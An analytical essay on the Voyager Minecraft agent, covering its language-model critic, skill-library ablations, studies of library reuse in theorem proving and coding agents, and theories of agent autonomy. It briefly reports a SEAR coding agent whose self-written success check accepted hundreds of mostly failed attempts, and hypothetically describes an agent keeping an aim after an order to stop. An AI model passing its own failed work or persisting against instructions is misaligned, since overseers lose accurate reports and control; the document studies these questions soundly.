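Voyager checks a skill only by having a language model judge the outcome. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of skill libraries, lists this check as a unit test, but programmers usually use that term for a short program that runs code on a known input and compares the result with the correct answer. Voyager has neither a known input nor a stored correct answer.

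The critic is stricter than a check that the code ran. In their comparison with AutoGPT, an earlier tool that splits a goal into subgoals, Wang and colleagues counted a subgoal as complete if the program raised no error. By that standard, `smeltFiveRawIron` would succeed even when it found nowhere to put the furnace, because it then prints a message and ends normally. The critic would count this as a failure because there would be no ingots.

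A language model can also handle wording that a simple inventory check would misjudge. In one example in the critic's prompt, the task is to mine three wood logs and the bot has two oak logs and two spruce logs. This counts as success because both are wood and the bot may exceed the target. In another, the task is to mine five pieces of iron ore. The bot has no item called iron ore, but it succeeds because it has five pieces of raw iron, which is what the ore drops. Writing rules for all such cases in advance would be difficult because nobody knows which tasks GPT-4 will propose.

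### How the critic goes wrong

The critic judges many tasks by indirect evidence. The first two columns below come from its prompt, and the other two show how each rule could fail.

| Task | Evidence of success | Possible false acceptance | Possible false rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill 1 zombie | Rotten flesh in the inventory | The flesh is from an earlier zombie | The zombie dropped nothing |
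| Eat something | Hunger bar at 20 out of 20 | The bar was already full | The bot ate but is still hungry |
| Mine 3 wood logs | At least 3 logs in the inventory | The bot already had the logs | The program turned a log into planks |

The false acceptances all happen because the critic receives only the final state. A program could wander around for a minute, meet no zombies and still pass because the player had rotten flesh from the day before. Comparing the inventory before and after the program runs would catch this, as well as the case where the logs were there from the start. The curriculum already includes only tasks that GPT-4 can check from the player's status, but that does not guarantee that the program caused the status to change.

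Wang and colleagues report that the critic sometimes failed to recognise spider string as evidence that the bot had killed a spider. This may be because the prompt includes an example for zombies and rotten flesh but none for spiders. When this happens, the agent discards a program that worked. It can spend up to four iterations on a task it has already done, and then adds that task to its list of tasks that are too hard.

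False acceptances are harder to notice and probably more harmful, because the program enters the library and can become part of later ones. How common they are depends on the difficulty of the task as well as on the critic. Let p be the chance that an attempt really does the task, a the chance that the critic accepts a failed attempt, and r the chance that it rejects a successful one. The share of accepted programs that did not do the task is then

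F = a(1 − p) / [a(1 − p) + (1 − r)p]

Wang and colleagues give no error rate for the critic, but suppose it misjudges 5% of successes and 5% of failures. If half of all attempts succeed, 5% of the programs it accepts are bad. If only one attempt in ten succeeds, the share rises to 32%, because there are more failures to misjudge. The critic is therefore a much less reliable filter when tasks are at the edge of the agent's abilities, which is where a good curriculum keeps them.

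Measurements from robotics suggest automatic judges can be considerably worse than that. Li and colleagues cite a benchmark on which the best of thirteen image-based failure detectors had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where random guessing would get 0.5. Voyager's critic may do better, because reading an inventory is easier than judging from pictures whether a gripper has picked up a pot.

In SEAR, a benchmark in which coding agents practise simulated robot tasks, one agent had to write its own success check, which it calibrated on sixteen attempts. The check later accepted 699 attempts, 91% of which had failed. The agent had saved the verdicts in its memory as facts, and it scored 4.6%, while two other runs with the same set-up scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

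### One success in one world

Even a correct verdict shows only that the program worked once, with the items the bot had in its inventory, in the place where it stood, and perhaps with trees or ore nearby. Li argues more generally that tests based on running a program are precise but narrow, since passing one gives little evidence about other situations.

The version of `craftWoodenPlanks` that Wang and colleagues printed, for example, contains a bug. The program looks for a log in the bot's inventory and saves the result. If there is no log, it mines one but never updates the saved result. That result is still empty, so the program cannot find the matching plank and passes an undefined name to the crafting function. The program therefore works only if the bot already has a log, even though the call to `mineWoodLog` is there to handle the case where it doesn't.

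A single run with a log in the inventory would not reveal the problem. The description would not reveal it either, because GPT-3.5 would most likely write that the program mines a log if necessary.

Retries can hide a bug of this kind too. Voyager's software resets the world at the start of a run, but not between attempts. If the bot begins without a log, `craftWoodenPlanks` mines one and then fails. The same program succeeds on the next attempt because the log is now in the inventory. More generally, the software stores the program from the last attempt, which may have needed to do only the final part of the task, so the stored program may never have carried out the whole task.

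Wang and colleagues later placed the agent in a new world with its skill library but an empty inventory. This tested the whole agent, including GPT-4's ability to rewrite failing code, rather than each stored program separately.

### Removing self-verification

To measure what self-verification contributes, Wang and colleagues ran Voyager without it. The number of distinct items it obtained fell by 73%, from the usual 63 to about 17, a bigger drop than when they removed the game messages or the error messages.

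The experiment removed all of the critic's functions at once. Without a verdict on whether a task was done, the software always used all four rounds, so 160 iterations were enough for only 40 tasks. GPT-4 also no longer received the critic's advice on how to fix a failed attempt, and no check kept faulty programs out of the library.

Forty successful tasks could easily have produced more than 17 items, so the slower pace is probably not the whole explanation. But we cannot tell from the experiment how much of the drop came from storing bad programs. A version that used the critic to decide when to move on, but stored every program, would have isolated that effect. Wang and colleagues emphasise the timing, describing self-verification as a way to decide when to start a new task and when to retry an old one.

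Self-verification is also not enough by itself, as Reflexion's poor results without a curriculum show.

### Stricter rules for admission

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 require more evidence before they store a skill. A simple way to get it is to repeat the task. In ASPIRE, which Li and colleagues describe, coding agents write and repair programs for robots. When an agent finds a fix that might help with other tasks, a fresh agent has to reproduce the success on the original task before the fix enters a shared library. This guards against lucky runs and against agents that judge their own work too generously. The survey gives no figure for how much the check improves ASPIRE's results.

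Skill2Real and RoboBridge, two other robot systems, test each change to a skill from starting conditions they did not use when developing the change, because repeating the original task doesn't show that the skill works elsewhere. Skill2Real requires support from 25 such runs. RoboBridge replaces a skill only if the new version does better.

*SkillCommit* (He and Yang, 2026) applies similar checks to written instructions instead of code. When a language model gets a question wrong, a second model that has the correct answer writes a short piece of guidance. The system keeps the guidance only if the first model can solve the same question with it. It later tries to merge related pieces of guidance into a more general skill. Before merging them, it tests whether guidance written for one question also helps with the others, because two instructions can have similar wording and still conflict.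 With the merged version, the model must then solve every question it solved with the separate pieces. In one case, three attempts to extend a skill from five questions to a sixth failed, so the system kept the five-question version.

All three teams measured what happens without their checks.

| System and rule | Success with the rule | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill2Real: 25 runs from new starting conditions | 56.3% | 43.0% |
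| RoboBridge: better than the old version, first test set | 83% | 69% |
| RoboBridge: the same rule, second test set | 94% | 63% |
| SkillCommit: guidance must fix its own question | 71.1% | 53.3% |
| SkillCommit: merged skill must solve all its source questions | 71.1% | 48.9% |

The effects are large and all in the same direction, so admission rules clearly can matter, but the size of the effect in any one system is less certain. The SkillCommit figures come from 45 questions about basketball teams' salary limits, of which the full system got 32 right and the version without checks on merged skills got 22. He and Yang do not report how much their results vary between runs. Their first comparison also removed the chance to revise guidance that had failed, so part of the benefit may come from the revisions. On a legal task, where the model did well even without skills, removing either check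 lowered the score by only 5 to 7 points.

Some agents write tests for their own code. In *MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026), the agent can attach unit tests to a new skill. If it does, the skill must pass them in an isolated environment before the agent can store it. Skills without tests undergo a weaker check. Lin and colleagues say that passing does not guarantee correctness, and they do not measure the effect of the tests separately. A model that has misunderstood the task may write the same misunderstanding into the test. For example, a model that forgot about the case where the bot has no logs would probably forget to test it.

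Another approach is to admit a change provisionally. PSN, a system covered in Li's survey, reorganises its stored programs as it runs, and undoes a change if success on three recent tasks falls by more than 20%. This can catch damage that the original check missed, but only on the tasks it monitors. Li and colleagues give an example of a test that missed such damage. A robot system called DynaHarness took a routine for putting things into a microwave and extended it to all kitchen fixtures. The change passed its test, but in the next full evaluation the robot lost 79 successes on tasks that involved placing an object on a stove. Undoing the change restored them.

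Stricter checks are not always better. Li and colleagues report that, in a simulated pushing task, a very cautious statistical test rejected all 256 proposed improvements, while a less demanding one accepted 229 with no observed harm. In a related experiment, a system that used the less demanding test finished with 59.6% success, while one that accepted every update without a test but kept practising on earlier examples reached 100%. Both experiments involved updates to a learned controller in a very simple setting, so the results may not apply to stored programs. Another robot framework in the survey stores skills from successful runs with no further validation and still gains 12.5 to 25 percentage points on new starting conditions, which suggests that an imperfect library can be much better than none.

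One way around the problem in Minecraft is to have people supply the skills. *Odyssey* (2025) gives its agent 40 basic skills and 183 that combine them. According to Li and colleagues, the researchers wrote this library themselves, taking part of it from Voyager. This avoids relying on a language model's verdict, but it means the agent doesn't build its own library.

Voyager could keep that idea and still test its programs more thoroughly by running each new one again in a different world, starting with an empty inventory. This would take game time but no further code from GPT-4. It would expose the bug in `craftWoodenPlanks` immediately, and a program could no longer pass because of rotten flesh from an earlier fight. But the critic would still pass a program that was supposed to eat something and did nothing, because players enter a new Minecraft world with a full hunger bar.

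## What the skill library adds to performance

Wang and colleagues gave Voyager a skill library so that it wouldn't have to solve the same problem twice, much as programmers keep libraries of old code. They make three claims for the library without separating them. Stored skills should let the agent complete more tasks, they should reduce the effort each task takes, and both benefits should come from new programs that use old ones. Any of these claims could be true without the others. An agent may do better with a library only because the added machinery makes more requests to the language model. It may also reuse old code constantly without completing any task it would otherwise have failed.

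### Exploration with and without the library

Wang and colleagues ran Voyager and three competing agents, AutoGPT, Reflexion and ReAct, three times each, with a limit of 160 prompting iterations per run. In these runs, Voyager found 63 distinct items and travelled 2.3 times as far as its competitors, which often stayed in one small area. ReAct, an agent design in which a language model alternates between reasoning and acting, never made a wooden tool, and neither did Reflexion.

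To find out what the library contributed, the team also ran Voyager without it, keeping the other components. The table gives the average number of iterations each version took to make its first tool of each material, with the spread between runs after the ± sign.

| First tool | Voyager | Voyager without library | AutoGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 6 ± 2 | 7 ± 2 | 92 ± 72 |
| Stone | 11 ± 2 | 9 ± 4 | 94 ± 72 |
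| Iron | 21 ± 7 | 29 ± 11 | 135 ± 103 |
| Diamond | 102 (one run of three) | never | never |

The library brought no visible improvement up to stone tools, which agents reached two iterations later with it. This is unsurprising, because the library starts empty and holds only a handful of programs after ten iterations. With the library, the average number of iterations needed to reach iron tools fell from 29 to 21, but runs of the same version differed from each other by about as much. Only one of the six runs reached diamond tools, and it was one of the three with the library. If the library had no effect, the one successful run would still be among those three half the time.

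The table also shows how little of Voyager's lead over AutoGPT depends on the library. The largest speed claim in the paper is that Voyager reached wooden tools 15.3 times as fast, in 6 iterations against 92. Without the library, it was still about 13 times as fast. (AutoGPT's figure for iron is odd. Three runs that all stopped by iteration 160 cannot average 135 and vary by 103, so either a run went past the limit or the printed spread is wrong.)

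Better evidence for the library comes from later in the runs. Without the library, the number of distinct items tended to level off, while the full version kept finding new ones. A library should matter most then, because later tasks have more steps and GPT-4 would otherwise have to rewrite all of them from the basic helper functions. But Wang and colleagues don't give a percentage for this loss, although they do for the random curriculum and for self-verification, and the comparison again uses three runs of each version.

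### The same skills in a new world

The second experiment tested a skill library that was already filled. Wang and colleagues emptied the bot's inventory, put it in a new world and gave it four tasks it had not learned, which were to make a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword and a compass, and to fill a bucket with lava. Each agent had three attempts at each task, with up to 50 iterations per attempt. The researchers chose the tasks and GPT-4 broke them into subgoals, without the automatic curriculum. The results therefore measure only how well an agent carries out assigned tasks, not how it picks its own.

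| Task | Voyager | Voyager without library | AutoGPT with Voyager's library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 ± 3 (3 of 3) | 36 (2 of 3) | 39 (1 of 3) |
| Golden sword | 18 ± 7 (3 of 3) | 30 ± 9 (3 of 3) | 30 (1 of 3) |
| Lava bucket | 21 ± 5 (3 of 3) | 27 ± 9 (3 of 3) | none |
| Compass | 18 ± 2 (3 of 3) | 26 ± 3 (3 of 3) | 30 (2 of 3) |

Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts with the library and in 11 of 12 without it. A difference of one attempt is no evidence that the library raises the success rate. The tasks may have been too easy to reveal an effect, since GPT-4 could nearly always write the necessary programs from scratch within 50 iterations.

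There is better evidence that the library saves effort. Voyager needed an average of about 19 iterations across the four tasks with the library and 30 without it. It needed fewer iterations with the library on every task, which would happen only one time in sixteen if the library made no difference. The gap is clearest for the compass, where the runs varied least, but for the lava bucket it is no larger than the spread between runs.

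This saving does not include the iterations used to build the library. If the library came from one exploration run of 160 iterations, saving 11 iterations per task would offset that run after about fifteen tasks. This comparison may be too harsh, because the exploration run had its own purpose and the skills were a by-product.

The four tasks were also more familiar than the paper's word "unseen" suggests. Buckets and compasses contain iron, and the other two tasks require an iron pickaxe. With its library, Voyager finished each task in about as many iterations as it had taken to make its first iron tool during exploration. Much of the saving probably came from the steps up to iron, because the library already had programs for them.

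AutoGPT failed all 12 attempts on its own and succeeded in 4 of 12 with Voyager's library. If the library had no effect and the successes had fallen at random between the two sets of attempts at each task, all four would have occurred with the library about one time in twenty. This is reasonable evidence that the stored programs are of some use to an agent that didn't write them. Wang and colleagues call the library a "plug-and-play asset", which seems too strong for a success rate of one in three.

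Voyager without a skill library did far better than AutoGPT with one. Both agents had subgoals from GPT-4, error messages and reports on the state of the game. AutoGPT mainly lacked self-verification, so checking and revising programs appears to have mattered more in this test than having a library of old ones.

Neither experiment measured skill reuse. Wang and colleagues show examples of stored programs that call one another, but they don't report how many successful programs called an old skill, how many adapted one, and how many used none of the five that the search returned.

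### What a with-and-without comparison measures

Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, reviews how researchers measure the benefit of skills and tools in language-model agents. Let μ(x) be the chance that an agent succeeds at task x, averaged over many repeated runs. The total effect of a library is then

τ = average over tasks x of [ μ_with(x) − μ_without(x) ]

Removing Voyager's library estimates a quantity of this kind, measured in distinct items or iterations instead of success. This is the right comparison for deciding whether to include the library. But the library gives GPT-4 functions to call, examples to copy and a longer prompt, and the total effect doesn't show which of these helped. Separating the effects is harder when researchers add several components at once. ASPIRE, the robot system with a shared skill library, went from 14% to 62% success in a test that Li and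 colleagues describe, but its designers had added the library together with a tool that records and replays each step of a program.

Zhang explains that the effect of the skills can't be isolated by comparing attempts in which the agent used one with attempts in which it didn't. The agent decides when to look for a skill, so the two groups of attempts will usually differ in difficulty. Matching each attempt with a run of the same task without the library removes that difference, but the runs in which the agent consults the library may still be the ones that were going to succeed anyway. Suppose the library is useless, every run succeeds or fails on a coin toss, and the agent happens to consult the library only in runs that are going to succeed. All of those runs succeed, while half of the matched runs do, so the useless library appears to add 50 percentage points to the success rate.

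The comparison that isolates a skill starts from one fixed moment. The experimenter saves the state of the run just before the agent would load the skill. From that point the run continues several times with the skill and several times without it, under the same rules and with the same remaining budget. Zhang gives the value of loading skill k in state s as

v(s, k) = [success with k − success without k] − λ × [cost with k − cost without k]

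where λ sets how much success a unit of cost is worth. If loading the skill raises the chance of success by 0.1 but adds a weighted cost of 0.2, its value is −0.1. The formula keeps success and effort apart until the last step, which Voyager's item count cannot do.

Minecraft would suit such an experiment well. A researcher could copy the world, the inventory and the task record when Voyager starts a new task, then have GPT-4 write the program with and without `craftWoodenPlanks` in the prompt. A third version could include an unrelated program of the same length, to separate the effect of the skill's content from the effect of a longer prompt. LYRA succeeded much less often with random library entries, which suggests that the content matters, at least in robotics.

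Small numbers of runs make results from any of these designs unreliable. Zhang considers two equally good versions of an agent, each with a 50% chance of success on each of three runs. A given version will have fewer successes than the other 34% of the time, and the two will tie 31% of the time. The Voyager experiments also used three runs per method, so a difference of one success on one task is very weak evidence that one method is better.

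### Libraries that hardly anyone used twice

Researchers have counted reuse more carefully in mathematics. LEGO-Prover uses a language model to turn proofs written in English into formal proofs that the program Isabelle can check. It stores lemmas (small proven results) and retrieves them for later problems, much as Voyager retrieves programs. The LEGO-Prover paper reported better results than earlier methods and credited the growing library.

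Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, examined LEGO-Prover's published logs. They counted a lemma as reused only if it appeared in at least two solutions, since a single appearance may mean only that the system had divided one problem into parts. LEGO-Prover had learned over 20,000 lemmas. Of these, 1,233 had been in the prompt for a successful proof, and one appeared word for word in two solutions. A search for lemma names alone found six, and no lemma appeared in three solutions.

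The same study examined TroVE, which solves mathematical word problems by writing Python programs and saves helper functions for reuse. TroVE generates fifteen programs per problem, five of them with instructions to use the library, and picks an answer largely by majority vote. Across 3,201 test questions, correct solutions reused a saved function three times. Only two functions were involved, one that tested for perfect squares and one that tested for primes. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues then removed access to the library but still generated fifteen programs per problem. Accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tested, significantly in two of them, and fell slightly in geometry. They attribute TroVE's benefit to voting over many answers.

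In another test, LEGO-Prover had a separate library for each problem, so no lemma could pass from one problem to another. It solved only one problem fewer than the normal version. This is weaker evidence because the test used just 12 problems and two trials, and a shared library has less chance to be useful with so few problems.

LEGO-Prover's creators had anticipated part of this criticism. They wrote that many skills cannot be reused directly but still help as reference examples. Voyager's narrow programs, such as `smeltFiveRawIron`, need the same defence. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, tested it by measuring how much of a lemma survives in a finished proof:

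d = (words of the lemma deleted or replaced) / (words in the lemma)

Insertions don't count toward d, because a lemma may be a small part of a long proof. For a 20-word lemma, d is 0 if all the words appear in the proof in the right order, and 0.25 if five of them have to change.

By this measure, lemmas that the system had retrieved were closer to the finished proofs than other lemmas from the same library, so the language model did use the lemmas in its prompt. But when Berlot-Attwell and colleagues looked for lemmas that were close to two different proofs, the retrieved ones did no better than the rest. The model apparently adapted each lemma for only one problem. Word-for-word reuse had disappeared in these newer runs. The lack of reuse across problems was partly due to the search, which for some problems returned only lemmas that it returned for no other problem.

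The 2025 study also compared LEGO-Prover with Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler method that asks the model for a proof directly, without a library. Each LEGO-Prover attempt cost about six times as much, or fourteen times as much with OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, mainly because a second set of processes constantly wrote and improved lemmas. The table shows the share of problems solved.

| Language model | Simple method | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same cost |
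|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| o3-mini | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |

With the same number of attempts, LEGO-Prover looks better on two of the three models, but this advantage disappears at the same cost. Because a library might need time to become useful, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also extended the simple method's runs to match LEGO-Prover's full budget. The simple method stayed level or ahead throughout, although o3-mini was too expensive to run to the full budget. The two stronger models were also run on only a tenth to a fifth of the test problems. The released code had loaded the test problems into the part of LEGO-Prover that improves lemmas, and it is unclear how this affected the results.

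Zhang argues that a comparison at equal cost undermines the explanation that the whole package works because of its library. Zhang also considers the original comparison valid, because someone with money to spare may reasonably ask whether the package works better.

### How far this applies to Minecraft

Voyager's tasks overlap much more than competition problems do. Almost every tool in Minecraft needs planks, sticks, a crafting table and an earlier tool, so a program for making planks is useful dozens of times. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that TroVE's test questions were too diverse to reward a library, and that Python's standard libraries already covered what the questions shared. They leave open whether the two systems could learn reusable functions from better-suited problems. Voyager did reuse at least some code directly, since `craftWoodenPlanks` calls `mineWoodLog`.

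The objection about cost is also weaker for Voyager's own ablation, because Voyager has no separate process that keeps rewriting old skills. The library adds only GPT-3.5's descriptions and the retrieved programs in each prompt, which make an iteration somewhat more expensive, but far less than six times as expensive. The objection is stronger for the comparison with AutoGPT, since each Voyager iteration includes a check by GPT-4 that AutoGPT doesn't make. Wang and colleagues count iterations and don't report what the agents would achieve for the same money.

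Minecraft is in one respect a harder setting for a skill library than theorem proving. Isabelle accepts only valid proofs, so every lemma in LEGO-Prover's library is correct, but Voyager's library can contain programs that never worked as described. If a library of correct lemmas can go almost unused, it would be worth counting how often Voyager's programs are reused. The count would be simple, because a text search can find each stored program's name in later programs.

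### Later systems that do reuse their skills

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) have since achieved a much better result in theorem proving with *DreamProver*. They accept the finding that LEGO-Prover hardly reused its lemmas, and one of them, Xujie Si, co-authored both critical studies. Their system alternates between two stages. In the first, it tries to prove a set of training problems and collects the intermediate results. In the second, it groups results with similar meanings and has a language model write a more general lemma for each group. A lemma enters the library only after the system has proved it, and once the library is full, new lemmas replace the least used ones.

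On 154 inequality problems that were not in the training set, Zhang and colleagues compared several versions of the system.

| Version | Problems proved |
|---|---|
| Full system | 104 |
| One pass, without repeated refinement | 76 |
| One pass, and without grouping similar results | 53 |
| No library | 55 |
| One pass, with retrieval similar to LEGO-Prover's | 61 |

A good library nearly doubled the number of proofs, while a large, unsorted one was no better than none. This suggests that LEGO-Prover's problem was what it stored, and that language models can use a library if its contents are general enough. The effect was smaller in robotics, where a system called LRLL periodically rewrites recurring code as general functions. LRLL succeeded on 88.1% of tasks that combined old and new skills, compared with 80.6% without the rewriting. Voyager has no such step and keeps each program more or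 less as GPT-4 wrote it for a single task.

Across inequalities, number theory and combinatorics, an average of 58% of DreamProver's lemmas appeared in at least one test proof. This standard is looser than requiring two solutions, but it is fair because the lemmas came from other problems, so even a single use is a transfer. In the inequality problems, 35 lemmas were used 93 times in total. In number theory, 29 lemmas were used only 37 times, so most helped just once. DreamProver also produced about half as much text per problem as the best competing agent, but that figure excludes the work of learning the library.

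*SkillCraft* (Chen, Gai and colleagues, 2026) tested skill reuse in a setting closer to Voyager's, where an agent acts through programs. Its 126 tasks involve web services and data files, and each repeats the same steps for three to five items, such as different code repositories. The agent can save a sequence of steps as a skill and call it again. All eight models tested used fewer tokens, the word fragments that providers charge for, with reductions ranging from 11% for MiniMax-M2.1 to 79% for GPT-5.2. Success improved less consistently. The number of completed tasks rose from 109 to 114 for GPT-5.2, from 91 to 108 for GLM-4.7, and from 55 to 56 for Kimi-K2-Thinking.

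These results support the claim about effort more strongly than anything in the Voyager paper, but the conditions were favourable. Chen and colleagues designed the tasks to repeat, and they calculated the savings only from tasks that a model completed both with and without skills. They report that models called each saved skill between 3.2 and 4.8 times on average. These calls need not mean that skills from one task helped with another, because tasks contain 3.7 items on average, and a model that wrote one skill per task and ran it once for each item would call each skill about 3.7 times. Skills did transfer between tasks in a separate test, where Gemini 3 Pro completed 19 of 21 hard tasks with skills it had saved from easier ones, compared with 16 without them.

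When Chen and colleagues let skills call other skills, GPT-5.2's success rate dropped from 90% to 79%, and it used more than twice as many tokens as with simple skills. In one failure, a basic skill for looking up dog breeds returned an empty field for a rare breed, and the two skills built on top of it crashed. Wang and colleagues present building skills from other skills as a main strength of Voyager's library, but the bug in `craftWoodenPlanks` could spread in the same way.

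The benefit of a skill also depended on which model wrote it. In a small test on eight tasks, skills written by Anthropic's Claude cut token use by 54% to 81%, whichever of four models used them. With skills written by MiniMax, the change ranged from an 18% reduction to a 48% increase. AutoGPT's four successes with Voyager's library may therefore have depended on the skills having been written by GPT-4, one of the best coding models of its day.

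### A library written by people

Odyssey is a Minecraft agent whose designers supplied its skill library. According to Li and colleagues, the designers report that a language model with eight billion parameters, small by current standards, mostly failed to write working code for open-world exploration without the library but succeeded with it. GPT-4 could already write most of the programs it needed in the new-world test, and the library mainly saved it some iterations.

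Odyssey's result fits what Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect at the end of their case study, that language models can use good tools but have trouble making general ones, and would do better with libraries written by people. The result is evidence that working skills help an agent, but not that an agent can build a library of them by itself.

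## What it means for an agent to set its own goals

A skill library helps an agent carry out tasks, no matter who chose them. In Voyager, GPT-4 chooses the tasks, guided by an aim the designers wrote into its prompt. One might say that the agent sets its own goals, a phrase that can mean at least four things.

### Four meanings of the phrase

In the weakest sense, an agent sets its own goals when it chooses the steps toward an end that someone else gave it. In a stronger sense, it chooses whole tasks under an open-ended instruction such as "explore", which names no particular result and never counts as finished. An agent might also originate a final aim, one it doesn't pursue for the sake of anything else. Or it might keep an aim after someone tells it to stop, or abandon one it was told to keep.

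| What the agent does | Example | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses steps toward a given end | It has to get a diamond, so it makes an iron pickaxe | If it loses the pickaxe, it makes another and goes on looking for diamonds |
| Chooses tasks under an open brief | Its brief is to explore, and it decides to look for a jungle | Its choices vary with the surroundings, and they change when the brief changes |
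| Originates a final aim | It has no brief, and it starts collecting every kind of flower | It does the same in other worlds, gives up other things for it and has no further use for the flowers |
| Keeps or revises an aim against instructions | It goes on collecting flowers after an order to stop | It follows other orders but not this one |

Choosing steps is the easiest of these to observe, and many ordinary programs do it. For example, when a road is closed, a route planner picks another route to the same address.

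An open brief leaves more choices to the agent, but it may still explain the pattern of those choices. An experimenter can test this by changing the brief and keeping everything else the same. If an agent collects flowers when told to "explore" and weapons when told to "prepare for war", the brief is directing its choices, but if it collects flowers in both cases, something else is. The difference between an end and a brief is also a matter of degree, since "make the house nicer" has no definite end state but still rules out most of what the agent could do.

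Showing that an agent has originated a final aim is much harder. An agent given no task may still take its direction from examples in its prompt or from its training data. Surprising behaviour isn't enough evidence either, since a program that picks actions at random is also surprising. An apparent final aim may also be a step toward something else. If the agent collects flowers to trade them, for example, it should stop when trading becomes impossible.

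Resistance to instructions is easier to test, as long as the agent understands the instruction it fails to follow. But resistance is weak evidence about where an aim came from. A soldier who keeps fighting after an order to surrender may be pursuing an aim given to him entirely by his superiors, and a novelist who invented her own plot may drop it at her editor's request.

### Motivations, drives and agendas

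Computer scientists argued about these distinctions in the 1990s, when "agent" was becoming a popular word for many kinds of software. Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, set out definitions in Z, a notation for specifying software that is based on set theory. They start with objects, which have features and can perform actions. The other two classes add one thing each:

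agent = object + goals, where goals ≠ ∅

autonomous agent = agent + motivations, where motivations ≠ ∅

An agent has at least one goal, which is a state of affairs to achieve in the environment. An autonomous agent also has at least one motivation.

Agents in this sense can be very simple. A coffee cup is an agent while it holds someone's coffee, because it serves that person's goal. It doesn't need to represent the goal. When the cup is not in use, it is only an object.

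In Luck and d'Inverno's framework, a coffee cup gets its goal from the person drinking from it. They conclude that some agents must generate their own goals, because the chain would never end if every agent took its goals from another. These agents generate goals from motivations, which are desires or preferences that lead to goals but don't describe a state of the world. For example, greed is a motivation that might produce the goal of robbing a bank.

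Their main example is a factory robot. With no goal, the robot can only move at random, and they class it as an object. If it has the goal of riveting a panel to a hull, it is an agent. They call it autonomous once it has three motivations: achievement (defined as fixing tyres to cars), hunger (keeping its power up) and self-preservation (avoiding breakdowns). The robot normally generates goals of attaching tyres, but it may generate the goal of recharging when its power is low, or of pausing when it is about to overheat.

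The robot presumably didn't develop its interest in tyres by itself. Luck and d'Inverno still count it as autonomous because it generates its specific goals in response to circumstances. They require an agent to generate its own goals, but a designer can supply the motivations behind them.

This depends heavily on the difference between a motivation and a goal, which is small in the robot's case. "Keep the battery charged" describes a state of affairs about as well as "rivet the panel" does. A designer could apparently make an agent autonomous just by calling its standing instruction a motivation. To rule this out, Luck and d'Inverno would need to explain how motivations generate goals, which they leave to later work. They also treat autonomy as all or nothing, so they cannot say that the robot has a little of it.

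*Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) gives an even more permissive definition. An autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", in a way that affects what it senses later. The agenda can be evolved drives, as in animals, or goals that another agent designed into it. An agenda therefore counts as the agent's own if it drives the agent's behavior, regardless of where it came from.

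A payroll program fails this definition because its output doesn't normally affect its later input, and because it runs once and then waits for someone to start it again. Its purpose belongs to the accounts department, but that isn't why it fails. A thermostat meets the definition because it senses the temperature and switches the heating on or off, which changes the temperature it senses next. Franklin and Graesser accept this result and remark that strange things sometimes happen at the extremes of a definition.

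Franklin (1997), in *Autonomous Agents as Embodied AI*, traces an agent's agenda to its drives. Each drive is the root of a tree that branches into broad goals and then narrower ones, and the narrowest goals make up the agenda. A thermostat has a single drive, to keep the temperature within a range. Virtual Mattie, a program that handled seminar announcements by email, had about six. In Franklin's account, evolution or a designer supplies every drive, so an agent, human or artificial, may work out all its lower goals but not the drives they come from.

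### Working for someone else

The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi treats autonomy as a relation in which an agent is autonomous from someone and with respect to something. A delivery driver, for instance, may be free to choose the route but not the destination. In *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (2011), he separates executive autonomy, or freedom in how to achieve a goal, from motivational autonomy, or having goals of one's own. He regards only motivational autonomy as complete.

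He explains the contrast further in a commentary in *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy* (Duch, Tan and Franklin, 2012). A system with autonomous goals follows its own internal motives, while a system without them executes orders from outside and can adapt only the timing and the means. An agent given an open brief fits neither description exactly. It decides what to achieve as well as how, but the reason for achieving anything still comes from the person who wrote the brief.

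An agent with its own motives can also take on the goals of others, which Castelfranchi calls adoption. In a simplified version of his notation, agent x adopts the goal p from agent y when

Goal(x, p) because Believes(x, Goal(y, p))

An adopted goal is one that x has because x believes that y has it, and that x keeps only as long as y does. This suggests a way to test whether a goal is adopted. If x learns that y has lost interest, x should drop an adopted goal but keep one it holds for independent reasons.

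An agent that adopts another's goal has its own motive for doing so, so it isn't a mere instrument. It may care about the other person for their own sake, or want something in return, like the butcher and baker in Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations*, who feed their customers to earn a living. Or the two may share a goal that neither can reach alone. An agent that adopts an order could also violate it. Castelfranchi contrasts this with goals that someone writes into a system, which the system has no real choice about following.

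He also allows that an agent can learn final goals, including some that began as means. For example, a person might take up running to lose weight and keep running long after losing it.

### Agents that invent goals to practise

Researchers in developmental AI want learning agents to set themselves challenges that have no immediate use, as people do when they build Lego structures or learn to play tennis. They give these agents intrinsic motivations, which are internal rewards for things like exploring or gaining control over the environment. *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas et al., 2023) defines autotelic agents as those with an intrinsic drive to represent, generate, pursue and master their own goals. The word "autotelic" combines the Greek for "self" and "goal".

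Their agent, LMA3, lives in a text-based kitchen with 7 ingredients, 4 tools and 7 pieces of furniture. An episode lasts 25 steps, and the kitchen is identical at the start of each one. The agent receives no list of goals and no score. GPT-3.5 supplies three components around it:

1. The goal generator reads what happened in the previous episode and a list of up to 60 goals that the agent has already achieved. It proposes a new, more complex goal and breaks it into two to four goals from the list.
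2. The relabeler reads a record of the attempt and describes up to ten things the agent achieved, whether or not the agent was trying to do them.
3. The reward function checks the same record and decides which of these goals the agent really achieved, including the one it was pursuing.

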